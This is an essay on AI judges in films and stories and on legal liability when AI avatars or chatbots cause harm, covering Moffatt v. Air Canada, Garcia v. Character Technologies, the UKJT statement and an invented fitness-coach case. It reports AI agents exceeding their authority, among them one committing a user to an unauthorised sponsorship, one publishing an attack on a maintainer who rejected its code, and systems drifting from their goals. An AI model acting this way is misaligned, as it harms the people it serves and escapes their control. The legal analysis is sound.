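# AI Judges and AI Avatars on Trial: Who Is Liable for an Avatar's Harm, and Whether a Machine Can Sentence a Person

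## The AI court in fiction and on stage

In some films and stories, an AI system sits as judge and decides both guilt and punishment. In others, a company director or the AI system itself stands trial for harm the system did. Both situations have counterparts outside fiction. Some American courts already consult software on whom to detain before trial and what sentence to pass, and companies sell talking digital copies of real people, whose advice customers may regret following. Fictional courts are a useful place to begin because their authors had to settle questions that general talk about "robot judges" leaves vague, such as who speaks for the accused and what happens when the court is wrong.

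### The procedure in *Mercy*

Timur Bekmambetov's film *Mercy*, released in January 2026, is set in Los Angeles in 2029. Violent crime has overwhelmed the ordinary courts, and the city has turned to an AI court. According to The Hoya's *Mercy is guilty of being a very bad movie*, the rationale is that emotion clouds juries' verdicts. Chris Raven, a detective who championed the new court, wakes up hungover and strapped to a chair in it. Judge Maddox, an AI system with a woman's face and voice, appears on a huge screen in front of him and tells him he is on trial for murdering his wife. He remembers very little of the day.

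The evidence is available before the trial begins because the law obliges people to upload their recordings to a municipal cloud. RTÉ's *Mercy gets the wrong man in more ways than one* lists social media, doorbell cameras and police body cameras among the sources. Maddox uses this material to compute a guilt score, presented as the probability that the accused committed the offence. Raven's score is 97.5%, according to FlickDirect's *Mercy (2026) 4K Review* (2026), and he has 90 minutes to bring it down to 92%. Moviepie's *Mercy (2026)* explains that the court accepts there is reasonable doubt at that point. If he fails, the chair kills him when the time runs out.

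PRADT's *MERCY*, a personal blog post, has the most detailed account of the rules. It reports that a score of 80% is enough to open a trial, that the court has executed 18 people in two years, and that crime in the city has fallen by 68%. Oddly, if the 80% figure is right, a defendant charged at 85% starts the trial already below the threshold for execution and only has to keep the score from reaching it.

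Bahr, who reviewed the film for the Associated Press, notes that the city has done away with lawyers and juries and that the accused are guilty until proved innocent. Ma, in *SXSW Sydney*, pointed out before the film's release that there is also no appeal. The accused gets no legal help but can search every phone and camera in the city, a combination that Next Best Picture's *MERCY* (2026) describes as strange. The review adds that Raven is lucky to be a policeman because he has colleagues who can go out and investigate for him, help that an accused bus driver, for example, would not have.

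The guilt score also doesn't respond to evidence as one would expect. Gone With The Twins' *Mercy (2026)* (2026) objects that Raven's score stays the same when a new suspect is discovered, and that the court counts his DNA at the crime scene against him even though the scene is his own house. By the end, Raven has found the real culprit and, in The Hoya's reading, the AI judge has become a force for good that makes mistakes and learns from them, although those mistakes are executions of innocent people. Raven says that humans and AI both make mistakes, a line that Michigan Public's *An AI judge, a time-traveling 10-year-old and more in theaters* (2026) calls a copout. The criticism seems fair, because Raven's line doesn't address which mistakes a court may risk when its penalty is death.

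The screenwriter, Marco van Belle, recalls in The Writing Studio's *Mercy* that he got the idea from a news report that Estonia was creating an AI judge for civil cases. He moved the idea to a capital court to raise the stakes, and because public criticism of wrongful death sentences made it believable that a city would want a machine as a safeguard. But the Estonian judge did not exist. The Estonian Ministry of Justice's *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) calls a 2019 *Wired* article about such a project misleading and denies that the ministry even had the ambition. According to the AI Justice Atlas (2026), Estonia does have a semi-automated procedure for civil claims of up to 8,000 euros, in which a computer issues orders based on information the parties supply.

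### *The 28th*, and the judge who only signs

Corey (2026) complains in *Mercy Lacks Logic, Case Dismissed* that the film never fully explains how Los Angeles got around constitutional due process. Mark Stasenko's short story *The 28th* (2025) describes how such a change could happen. AI enters the American legal system through asylum cases, where no citizen has anything to lose. It spreads to small claims and workplace arbitration, AI public defenders take on poor defendants, and detectives get an AI adviser. Then a jury acquits the man who shot the governor of Illinois on live television. Riots follow, and in 2036 the country adopts a 28th Amendment, which abolishes the right to a jury and gives the work of judges and juries to AI agents.

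A criminal case now takes days. The investigating agent passes its evidence to a prosecuting agent, a defending agent and a deliberating agent. The deliberating agent returns a verdict and a recommended sentence, which a human "presiding" judge rubber-stamps, and nobody can appeal. The company that makes the agents insists that they are independent, but they share one "brain". Sibyl, the agent on the detectives' phones, can therefore predict what the defence will argue and how the deliberating agent will respond while it is still building a case. Almost every arrest ends in a conviction.

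Someone is murdering the jurors who acquitted the assassin, and Sibyl wrongly issues a warrant for Alex Mercer, the detective who trusts it most. Alex wears the brand of shoe that left prints at the scenes and has a victim's blood on his sole. Sibyl has also found in his messages a secret affair with the dead governor, which gives him a motive. All of this evidence is accurate, but Alex is innocent. The killer seems to be his partner, Elijah Booker, whose boots match a print that Alex found on a broken door. Elijah hates the system because it sent his son, a surgeon who obtained organs for sick teenagers, to prison for life. Alex once arrested a doctor for buying organs, on evidence from an agent that "didn't care about intent, only facts", and Stasenko leaves the reader to suspect that the doctor was Elijah's son.

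The law professor Elizabeth Joh responded to the story in *Automated Justice?*. She points out that American criminal justice already uses automated tools to direct police patrols, assess who should stay in custody before trial, and inform sentences and parole. In Stasenko's story, such tools replace people instead of guiding them. Joh rejects both detectives' attitudes, because Alex forgets that flawed people build AI systems and Elijah, in his nostalgia for intuition, overlooks how badly intuitive policing often worked. Two of her objections to Sibyl would hold even if its verdicts were usually right: a defendant cannot inspect its reasoning, and the private company that owns it has an interest in keeping that reasoning secret. Joh notes that some real defendants have already failed to get access to algorithms used in their cases because the makers claimed trade secrets. She concludes that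 AI is "a tool, not an answer", and would allow its use under oversight, for example to help public defenders get through hours of body-camera video.

Her contrast between guide and replacement corresponds to the difference between a decision aid, which advises a human judge who still makes the decision, and an AI judge, which decides the case itself. Matt McMillan, a technology lawyer whom Ma quotes, compares the decision aid to satellite navigation, which gives directions while the driver remains responsible. But Stasenko's court shows that this distinction may be of little help in practice. His court still has a human judge, who receives a recommended sentence and signs it, so the machine is formally a decision aid but in fact decides the sentence. Whether a system is a decision aid or an AI judge therefore depends on facts about the human judge, such as whether the judge has the time,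 information and legal power to refuse a recommendation, and whether any judge ever does.

### *The Jury Experience*

On stage the roles are usually reversed, and people judge what a machine has done. *The Jury Experience* is a courtroom show, about an hour long, in which the audience acts as the jury. It has played in more than 40 cities, according to Secret Los Angeles, which advertises another performance of its AI case, *Death by AI*, for January 2027. In that case a self-driving taxi swerves into the cycle lane to avoid a head-on collision with a car overtaking on the wrong side of the road, and kills a cyclist. The defendant is the chief executive of the company that made the AI. The prosecution argues that he released the technology too early, against safety advice. His lawyer replies that the system followed its programming and that nobody intended any harm. The lawyer also explains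 the trolley problem, the puzzle of whether one may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five.

The audience votes by phone at the start and again at the end, and the published results point in opposite directions. Midbrow's *The Jury May Be Seated* (2025) describes a July 2025 performance in Detroit where 79% voted not guilty at first and 62% at the end. Heroux, who saw the show at Carleton University in Canada, reports that about 80% voted guilty both before and after the trial. The two audiences may have heard slightly different cases, since spectators also vote on whether to admit a piece of evidence, and both samples included only people who buy tickets. Still, the Carleton majority had formed before any witness spoke, which suggests that the votes largely reflect views people held when they arrived.

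Both reviewers questioned the choice of defendant. Midbrow's reviewer could not see why the executive was on trial and the overtaking driver was not, and Heroux found it odd that the taxi's passenger plays no part in the story. The script has the jury judge only the executive, by pressing one of two buttons. When the show came to Munich in June 2025, IEAI (2025), a research institute for AI ethics, listed the manufacturer, the software developer, the regulators, the passenger and even the vehicle as possibly responsible.

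### Two questions, and the legal terms for them

*The Jury Experience* is about who answers for harm done through an AI, while *Mercy* and *The 28th* are about whether an AI may judge a person. Answering one question settles very little about the other. Someone could consistently hold that a taxi company must pay for every death its software causes and that software would be the fairest judge of those claims. Both questions arise when an AI judge condemns an innocent person and someone has to answer for it. Neither *Mercy* nor *The 28th* follows its story that far. According to The Hoya, *Mercy* leaves the fate of its court open, and the two detectives in *The 28th* drive away.

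In law, to "answer for" harm can mean civil liability or criminal guilt. Civil liability is a duty to the injured party, who brings the case, and it normally means paying damages. Criminal guilt concerns an offence against society as a whole, which is why, as The Mississippi Bar's *The Difference Between a Civil and Criminal Case* explains, the government brings the case and the result may be a fine, probation or prison. In UW Law's *Three-Minute Legal Talks*, Bill Bailey of the University of Washington explains that an American criminal court must be convinced beyond a reasonable doubt, while a civil jury asks what is more likely than not. Bailey says the law never defines the civil test in percentages. The court in Mercy sets the stricter, criminal standard at 92%.

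*The Jury Experience* does not let its audience make this distinction. A spectator who thinks that the company should compensate the cyclist's widow, but that its chief executive is no criminal, cannot vote for that outcome. The defence's main point, that nobody meant any harm, is also a much stronger argument against a charge of murder than against a claim for money.

Only a legal person can owe damages or stand trial. The term covers human beings and bodies such as companies, which, according to Merriam-Webster's entry for *legal person*, have many of the rights and responsibilities of a natural person, including the ability to sue and be sued. An AI system is not a legal person under present law. This is why the executive is the one on trial, and why Alan Stoga's play *The Trials of Atlas* is science fiction. In the play, as the Tällberg Foundation's *Guilty or Not Guilty* (2026) recounts,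 the audience tries an AI for murder.

Judging also has two parts: the verdict, which is guilty or not guilty, and the sentence, which is the punishment after a guilty verdict. Mock trials with real AI systems or real lawyers have tended to take these one at a time. Three chatbots served as jurors at UNC School of Law in October 2025, while the Australian firm Lander & Rogers staged a debate about a sentence that an AI had proposed. *Mercy* combines the two, so that a score above 92% when the time runs out both convicts the accused and condemns him to death. Raven can argue that he did not do it, but the procedure has no stage at which a guilty person could argue for a lesser punishment.

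### What a story can show

In his story, Stasenko tells readers that the acquitted man shot the governor and that Alex killed nobody, so they know that both the human jury and the machine were wrong. No one has such knowledge of a real trial. To show that an AI judge would err less often than a jury, someone would need a way to tell when either is wrong, and for most verdicts the only check is the evidence the court already heard.

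The works also dictate what evidence is available. *Mercy* needs a city in which nearly everything is on record and accessible to the accused, because otherwise he could not defend himself from a chair. Real evidence has gaps, and the people who hold it do not always hand it over. *The Jury Experience* gives its jury too little evidence. According to its publicity, nothing in the car broke, which removes a main point of dispute after a real crash, and Midbrow's reviewer noted that the jury heard nothing about the vehicles' speeds or safety features. Without that information, nobody could say whether the people in the two cars would have died if the taxi had kept to its lane, and the defence's comparison with the trolley problem depends on whether they would have.

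*The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* argues against reasoning from such material. The essay opens with its author's experience that people respond to any mention of advanced AI by bringing up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. As MinibearRex (2011) summarizes the argument on the forum LessWrong, writers invent and select events for the purposes of fiction, so those events are in no way representative of the world. This seems right about frequencies and effects. The 68% fall in crime in *Mercy* is no reason to think that an AI court would deter anyone, and Alex's arrest does not show how often such a system would accuse the wrong man.

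A story's being fictional matters less when it works out the consequences of a rule. If the prosecutor, the defender and the judge all run on one model, an argument that the model rates as weak will fail at every stage, and a mistake it makes in the investigation is likely to go uncorrected at trial. Stasenko's plot makes these effects easy to see, but they follow from using one model for all three roles. Experiments would be needed to measure how strong they would be in a real court.

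### Three kinds of avatar, and the coach case

Judge Maddox is an avatar, a face and a voice with software behind them. The word "avatar" covers several arrangements, and the differences matter for responsibility. An animated figure may instead have a human behind it, as with VTubers, livestreamers who perform as drawn characters but speak their own words. Viewers may not always know who is speaking, however. *Entertainers Between Real and Virtual* (2025) raises the possibility that a bot could take control of a copied VTuber avatar, and calls for research on how to tell bots from human performers.

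An AI system produces an AI avatar's words or acts. Some AI avatars copy a real person. UBC's *AI clones made from user data pose uncanny risks* describes "AI clones", which imitate the looks, conversation or behaviour of an existing "source individual" in varying depth. Vendors call them digital twins, a label that Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026) question in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*. Other AI avatars copy nobody. *Urban Metaverse* (2025) describes AI-controlled figures that represent a group or an organisation rather than a specific individual. A company's invented customer adviser is one example, and Maddox is another. A customer who gets bad advice from an invented persona can turn only to the businesses behind it, whereas a copy also has a living original, whose name may be why the customer listened.

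Companies already sell AI copies of fitness coaches. The BBC's *The people creating digital clones of themselves* reported that one British firm, Coachvox AI, had about 150 customers, including a fitness coach. Twise's *AI Twin for Fitness Coaches* advertises a twin that clients can consult mid-workout, "answering only from what you've coached". The coach case below is an invented example in which such a product does harm.

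Ana, a fitness coach, licenses an AI avatar of herself. One company, the operator, offers the avatar to clients, and another, the developer, built the AI model it runs on. The avatar tells a client to stop taking a prescribed drug. The client stops and ends up in hospital. The operator's manager had already received two complaints and ignored both.

The avatar gave the advice, but it is not a legal person and the client cannot sue it. That leaves Ana, the operator, the manager and the developer. The client would not have heard that advice in that voice without something each of them did, and a civil court could in principle consider whether any of them is liable. The manager's position is the most awkward, because the manager had warnings and did nothing, and what a person knew beforehand matters a great deal in a criminal case.

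## Who pays when an AI avatar causes harm

In the coach case, an invented example, a fitness coach's AI copy told a client to stop taking a prescribed drug. The client has been in hospital and wants compensation. A civil court would ask in turn whom the client can sue, whose statement the advice was, whether that person owed the client a duty of care and breached it, whether the breach caused the injury, and whether a contract moves the cost to somebody else. Few courts have yet worked through these questions for an AI system. The most useful material comes from a small-claims decision in British Columbia, a preliminary ruling in Florida about a teenager's death, and a statement of English law that a group of lawyers published in July 2026. The coach case isn't set in a particular country, and its outcome would depend partly on which country's law applied.

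### Whom the client can sue

An avatar cannot be a defendant because it is not a legal person. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an industry-led body that promotes the use of English law for new technology, starts from this point in its Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms, which Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains that responsibility must therefore fall on the people and companies that develop, deploy and use AI systems. The UKJT's statement deals with unintended harm and describes existing law without proposing reforms. It does not bind any court, but according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), judges will probably find it persuasive.

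In the UKJT's view, nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI system does. Vicarious liability makes one person answer for another's wrong, as an employer does for an employee's, even if the employer was not at fault. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, explains that the doctrine requires another person who committed the wrong, and an AI system is not a person. If the operator employed Ana and she carelessly told a client to stop a drug, the operator would have to pay for her mistake. If an avatar gives the same advice, the operator is not vicariously liable, and the client has to show that a human was at fault.

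The coach case involves such a person. Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group behind the statement, says in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that employers remain vicariously liable for employees who act wrongfully while using AI. The operator's manager received two complaints and ignored both. If that was careless, the operator is liable, as it would be for any other carelessness by its staff. The client then has little reason to sue the manager personally, since the company probably has more money.

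The UKJT sorts participants in the AI supply chain into data providers, foundation model developers, application developers, hosting suppliers, users and affected third parties. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that other companies build products on, so the developer in the coach case fits that category, and the operator is roughly an application developer. Ana is harder to place. Her recordings and past advice make her a data provider, but the client came because of her name, and the list has no category for people who lend their name to an AI product.

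### Whose statement it was

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case, the airline tried to avoid responsibility for its chatbot's advice. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and Moffatt visited Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver. The site's chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But its answer linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt paid the full fare in both directions and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the refund. One of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

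The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which is a tort (a civil wrong that does not depend on a contract). Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers did not have to check one part of it against another. Moffatt had claimed 880 Canadian dollars and received 650.88 in damages, or 812.02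 with interest and fees.

Relying heavily on this decision would be unwise. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email sent to other private-law scholars five days after the ruling, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The finding of carelessness seems to be its weakest part. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about the nature of its chatbot, and Rivers had no evidence of how the airline had built or tested it. He found a lack of reasonable care because the chatbot gave a wrong answer beside a link to the right one. A higher court might ask what the airline itself had done wrong.

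On attribution, the legal step of treating a statement as a particular person's, the UKJT reaches a similar result through a more general test. As Slaughter and May summarise it, a person could be liable for a chatbot's false statement if they held the chatbot out as communicating on their behalf, or represented, even by implication, that its statements are true. Someone who merely passes on AI output as AI output, with no knowledge or belief about its contents, is probably not responsible for its accuracy. The operator in the coach case could hardly use this exception, because it sells advice through an avatar that it presents as a version of a qualified person. A notice that the advice is "AI-generated" would not change what the clients are paying for. The developer, by contrast, has not presented the avatar as speaking for it, and the client may never have heard of the developer.

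Liability for defamation depends instead on who published the statement. Mishcon de Reya explain that, under the test in the final version of the UKJT's statement, this means anyone who "participated in, or authorised" the publication. Companies are more likely to meet the test if they review the AI's output before publication, or if they deliberately deploy the AI to publish statements to the public in the course of business. A company that skips review to avoid meeting the test also takes a risk because, as Whittaker notes, several common defences will not be available for wholly AI-generated statements that no human has reviewed.

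The test could be difficult to apply, as a real incident shows. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts a February 2026 report by a volunteer software maintainer that an autonomous coding agent had written and published a personal attack after the maintainer rejected its code. The person running the agent had reportedly allowed it to blog but had not read the post, and so had authorised publication in general without authorising this text. When the UKJT called the question "highly fact-specific", it was probably thinking of whether the general permission or the lack of specific approval matters.

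### Duty and carelessness

The client should have little trouble showing that the operator owed a duty of care. Rivers derived Air Canada's duty from the commercial relationship between a service provider and a consumer, and the operator and the client have the same relationship. For England, SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that careless users of AI are likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, and that developers of task-specific applications may often owe duties of care. Foundation model developers are less likely to be liable when the harm comes from an unforeseeable or inadequately tested use of a general-purpose model.

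The last point favours the developer in the coach case, though perhaps not strongly. Some people who train with a fitness coach take medication, and some of them will ask about it. The developer would struggle to argue that health questions were an unforeseeable use of a model that answers questions on every subject. Its better argument is that the operator turned the model into a coach and should have tested it in that role. That argument would be weaker if the developer's own tests had shown the model telling people to stop taking prescribed drugs and the developer had not warned its customers.

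An operator that owes a duty is liable only if it was also careless. According to Slaughter and May, the UKJT suggests that a court should focus on the careless acts that allowed a false output, such as decisions about design, testing and deployment, rather than on the output itself. The client would therefore need to find out whether the operator had told the avatar to refer questions about medicines to a doctor, and whether anyone had tried to make it break that instruction. This is more than the tribunal asked of Moffatt.

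The two complaints make the client's task much easier if they concerned medical advice, because from then on the operator knew of the danger and could have switched the avatar off. The client no longer has to prove that the original testing was poor. Complaints about late replies would help very little.

English law also imposes a few "non-delegable" duties, which a company cannot discharge by handing the task to someone else. The UKJT's examples are an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. According to Mishcon de Reya, a party with such a duty is likely to be liable when an AI system causes the harm the duty was meant to prevent, even if using the system was not negligent. An ordinary fitness company probably owes its clients no such duty. But if a hospital gave Ana's avatar to patients recovering from surgery and the avatar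 told one of them to stop taking a drug, the patient could probably claim from the hospital without proving that anyone there had been careless.

### When the avatar is a defective product

When product liability applies, the claimant must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but does not have to prove carelessness. Whether a chatbot is a product was one of the main disputes in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida.

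In April 2023, at the age of 14, Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI, an app on which people talk to AI personas called Characters. He talked mostly to Characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and to one described as a licensed therapist. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted within a couple of months. He took his own life in February 2024, moments after his last exchange with a Character. Garcia sued the company, its two founders, Google and Google's parent company. Her claims included product liability, negligence, failure to warn, deceptive trade practices and intentional infliction of emotional distress. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case before trial. In May 2025 the court let every claim proceed except the one for emotional distress. It did not decide whether the defendants were liable, because at that stage a court has to take the claimant's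 allegations as true.

The court held that Character.AI was a product only as far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from the ideas or expressions within it. American courts generally do not count ideas, words or images as products. In an earlier Florida case, however, a judge had accepted that the Lyft app was a product because the claimant complained about the app's design and not about any ideas it contained. Some of Garcia's allegations concerned what the Characters had written about sex and suicide. Others concerned design choices: the app did not confirm users' ages, had no means of reporting problems, gave users no way to exclude indecent content, and made the Characters imitate human mannerisms.

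A lawyer in the coach case could present the avatar's advice to stop the drug as a design defect, by arguing that the operator sold a health product that did nothing to catch questions about prescription drugs. With a language model, a complaint about design is hard to separate from a complaint about words, because the design produces the words. The court seems to have accepted this when it reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects. If every harmful sentence can count as the result of a missing safeguard, the exception for ideas and expressions may exclude few claims.

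The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred every claim, because users have a right to receive what the Characters write. The court allowed the company to rely on its users' rights. But it found that the defendants had only offered analogies to video games and social media, and had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) are speech. Speech expresses something, and in a 2024 Supreme Court case Justice Barrett had asked whether any human being makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves its decisions to an AI tool. The Florida judge thought Character.AI's output looked closer to that situation. The court said it was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at this stage, but it did not rule out the possibility, and a fuller argument later in the case might have succeeded.

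Duty was harder to establish than in *Moffatt*. Florida law does not normally hold anyone liable for another person's suicide unless they had custody of that person, and the company did not. The court relied on a broader rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others and can control it has a duty to them. It found it sufficient that Garcia had alleged the defendants knew the dangers when they released the app.

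The Florida court's treatment of Google is the closest guide to the developer's liability in the coach case. In Florida, a component supplier is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm. It can also be liable if it took a substantial part in building the component into the final product and so made that product defective. Google would not have been liable just for publishing technology that Character Technologies then imitated. But Garcia alleged that the model was developed on Google's architecture and that Google supplied computing services fitted to the company's needs, and the court found these allegations sufficient. By that reasoning, a developer whose engineers helped the operator build the coaching service is at risk of liability, while one that sells every customer the same access to its model is fairly safe unless the model itself is defective.

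No trial followed. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Character.AI and Google had agreed in principle to settle Garcia's lawsuit and several other families' lawsuits on undisclosed terms, with no admission of liability in the filings. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) explains that the court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy that October, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. A family with a judgment against the company alone might have recovered very little, which is a practical reason to look for a defendant further up the supply chain.

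The client's product liability claim would probably fail in England. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products even when the producers are not at fault, but the UKJT thinks the Act normally covers AI only when it is part of a physical object, and Ana's avatar is purely software. The Law Commission, which reviews the law for the government, is looking at whether to change this.

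The European Union has already done so in its revised Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, which counts software, including AI systems, as a product. The directive applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026, and the older rules still cover avatars already on the market before then. It also makes claims easier to prove. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company does not comply. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the company then has to disprove it. The preamble states that information as such is not a product, so a European court may have to separate advice from design much as the Florida court did. The EU had also planned a separate AI Liability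 Directive but has dropped it, according to Mishcon de Reya.

### Causation, and the defence that the avatar acted on its own

A client who can show that the operator was careless would still have to prove that the carelessness caused the loss. The usual test is whether the loss would have happened "but for" the carelessness. The client would have to prove that they would have kept taking the drug if the avatar had not advised them to stop, and that stopping it, rather than the underlying illness, put them in hospital. These are ordinary questions for witnesses and doctors. The client would also have to connect the advice with something the operator did or failed to do, which is harder because AI systems are opaque. The model may have produced the advice because of its training, the operator's instructions, or a video in which Ana told someone to throw away their supplements. Law Gazette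 reported the statement's warning that "liability gaps" may emerge over proving causation when autonomous systems make the decisions.

The UKJT points to one way around this difficulty. When several parties have each breached a duty and contributed to a single harm, an English court may accept that each "materially contributed" to it, even if no single contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it. Courts already reason this way in some industrial disease and clinical negligence cases. The approach would help if both the operator and the developer had been careless and nobody could separate the effects of their carelessness, but not if neither had been careless.

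If the manager could have corrected the avatar before the client asked about the drug, the client can show a simple chain of causes without explaining how the model works internally. The complaints had warned the operator, who left the avatar running, and the avatar then did what the complaints had described.

An operator would probably not escape liability by arguing that the avatar gave this advice without being told to. In law this is an argument about intervening causes. A knife manufacturer is not normally liable for a stabbing, because the attacker's free decision breaks the chain of causation, and the UKJT would usually treat deliberate misuse of an AI system in the same way. But Freshfields quote its conclusion that developers or deployers are "highly likely" to be liable for a system's own autonomous acts, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Under that test,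 the operator could be liable even though no one could have predicted the exact words the avatar used, because dangerous medical advice is a well-known kind of mistake for a chatbot that discusses health.

California has dealt with the same defence by statute. According to Yao, AB 316 prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomous operation as a standalone defence. The operator, it seems, can no longer defeat a claim just by blaming the avatar, but it can presumably still argue that it took reasonable care or that the client would have stopped the drug anyway. Barring this defence also doesn't settle how the operator and the developer should divide the damages.

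The client's own conduct may reduce the award. The UKJT gives the example of a driver who follows an AI-planned route despite knowing that it leads through serious hazards and that a safer road exists. A client whose doctor had said never to stop the drug suddenly would be in a similar position. A client who reasonably took the avatar for a competent adviser would have a good argument against a reduction, especially if the operator had advertised it as one.

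### What a contract can shift

The UKJT expects businesses in an AI supply chain to divide liability among themselves mainly by contract. The coach case involves at least three contracts: the client's terms of service with the operator, the operator's agreement with the developer, and Ana's licence to the operator.

The terms of service probably state that the avatar does not give medical advice and that the operator accepts no liability for it. In the United Kingdom this would not protect the operator from a claim for negligent injury, because the Consumer Rights Act 2015 prevents traders from excluding liability to consumers for death or personal injury caused by negligence. A clear warning could still be evidence that the operator took some care, or that the client should have known better. An operator that relies on its terms must also produce them. Air Canada told the tribunal that its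 tariff protected it but never supplied the relevant part, so the tribunal rejected that defence. Terms may also fail against young users. Garcia, for example, disaffirmed any contract that her son had made as a minor.

The agreements with the developer and with Ana cannot reduce the rights of the client, who never signed them, but they can shift the cost afterwards. The developer may have required the operator to indemnify it, meaning to reimburse it for any damages it has to pay. Ana would want the same promise from the operator, though her licence might instead make her guarantee that the material she supplied is accurate and safe. If the avatar drew its advice from that material, the operator could then try to recover its loss from her. But an indemnity is worth very little if the company that gave it has gone bankrupt.

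### If nobody was careless

The client has a good claim in the coach case because the manager ignored two complaints. If there had been no complaints, and the operator had tested the avatar well but its safeguards had failed once, the client would probably receive nothing in England. The UKJT's position is that without fault, and outside the narrow field of defective physical products, "the risk of harm lies where it falls".

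Gervais and Nay (2026) offer a way to a different result in *The Phantom Agent*. They agree that AI systems are not legal persons and see no need to make them so. They treat an AI system as a "non-personal agent" whose conduct the law can attribute to an identifiable human principal through existing doctrines on agents, employees, companies and electronic contracting. One is respondeat superior, the American name for an employer's liability for its employees' torts. Under this approach, a court could treat the avatar's advice as the operator's own conduct and ask whether a careful coach would have given it. Since a careful coach would not have, the operator would pay, however well it had tested the avatar.

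The UKJT and Gervais and Nay differ here because they understand vicarious liability differently. For the UKJT, it means taking over a liability that another person has already incurred, and an avatar cannot incur any. Gervais and Nay focus on attributing conduct, which something that is not a person can still produce. Fairness favors their approach, because a company should not escape liability merely by replacing its human coach with software. It is less clear whether their approach is already the law. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025), which surveys American routes to AI liability, calls it only plausible that respondeat superior could come to cover AI agents working for the people who design or use them. The employment analogy is also limited, because employers are liable only for what employees do within the scope of their work, and the operator could argue that the avatar's job was exercise,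 not medicine.

Yao builds a theory around that limit, distinguishing three types of interaction between a person and an AI system. In pure tool use, the person controls every step, and the ordinary rules on defective products and missing warnings apply. In collaborative planning, one side sets the course and the other carries it out. In autonomous drift, the system changes its goals without checking with anyone. Yao would have courts use the system's logs to classify the particular step that caused the harm, by asking whether a human had set an overall goal and whether a recorded chain of steps connects that goal to the harm. They would also ask whether the step was within the system's declared scope and permissions, and whether it was risky enough that the system should have asked for confirmation.

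In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Yao classes this as collaboration rather than drift because the sponsorship, though unauthorised, was a means to the goal the man had set. The man resembles someone who hires an independent contractor and leaves the methods to them, and who is therefore not normally liable for those methods. Responsibility would tend to fall on whoever supplied an agent able to make such commitments without asking, unless the man had knowingly authorised it to do so.

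In the coach case, the client followed the AI's instructions. If the client had asked whether to keep taking the drug, Yao would treat this as collaborative planning and apply the rules on negligent misrepresentation. The result would depend on how the avatar presented its advice. If it stated a guess as fact, with no sign of uncertainty and no source, the developer would be at fault. If it urged the client to ask a doctor first and the client ignored this, the client would bear part of the loss. Yao takes these rules from professionals who rely on consultants, such as lawyers who file citations that ChatGPT invented. A fitness client has no such training in checking advice, so a court should probably expect less of the client.

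If the client had instead asked only for a training plan, and the avatar had brought up the drug by itself over several weeks, Yao would probably call this drift. Yao would probably compare it to a frolic in employment law, which is an employee's substantial departure from the job for their own purposes and releases the employer from liability. In Yao's scheme, drift releases the user and makes the developer strictly liable for a design that had no mechanism for checking the system's course against the user's goals. Yao would resolve a case modelled on *Garcia* this way. But Character Technologies both built its model and ran the app, whereas in the coach case these are two companies. Either could have added the check, and Yao does not make clear which of them should pay.

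If nobody was careless and the avatar drifted, the client would probably bear the loss under the UKJT's reading of English law. Gervais and Nay's approach would probably put the loss on the operator, unless a court held that drug advice was outside the avatar's job. Yao's would probably put it on the maker of the defective design, who might be the developer. In the coach case as first described, where two complaints were ignored, the client would probably recover from the operator under all three approaches.

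Yao's most practical proposal is that companies that control an AI system's logs should have to preserve them, and that a court should be able to draw conclusions against a company whose logs are missing or selective. *Moffatt* offers a small precedent. Air Canada produced no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so the Civil Resolution Tribunal assumed that any such evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure. The same rule would greatly help a client who no longer has the conversation with the avatar.

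### What Ana owes, and what she can claim

Ana did not give the advice and may never have seen it. Under the UKJT's test for false statements, her liability depends on how she presented the avatar. If she told her followers that they could ask it anything they would ask her, she presented it as speaking for her. The claim against her is much weaker if she only licensed her face and voice and the operator wrote the advertisements. The client's belief that Ana was behind the advice is not enough by itself, because the test concerns what Ana represented or allowed others to represent on her behalf. She could also be liable for her own carelessness, for example if clients complained to her directly and she did not pass the complaints on.

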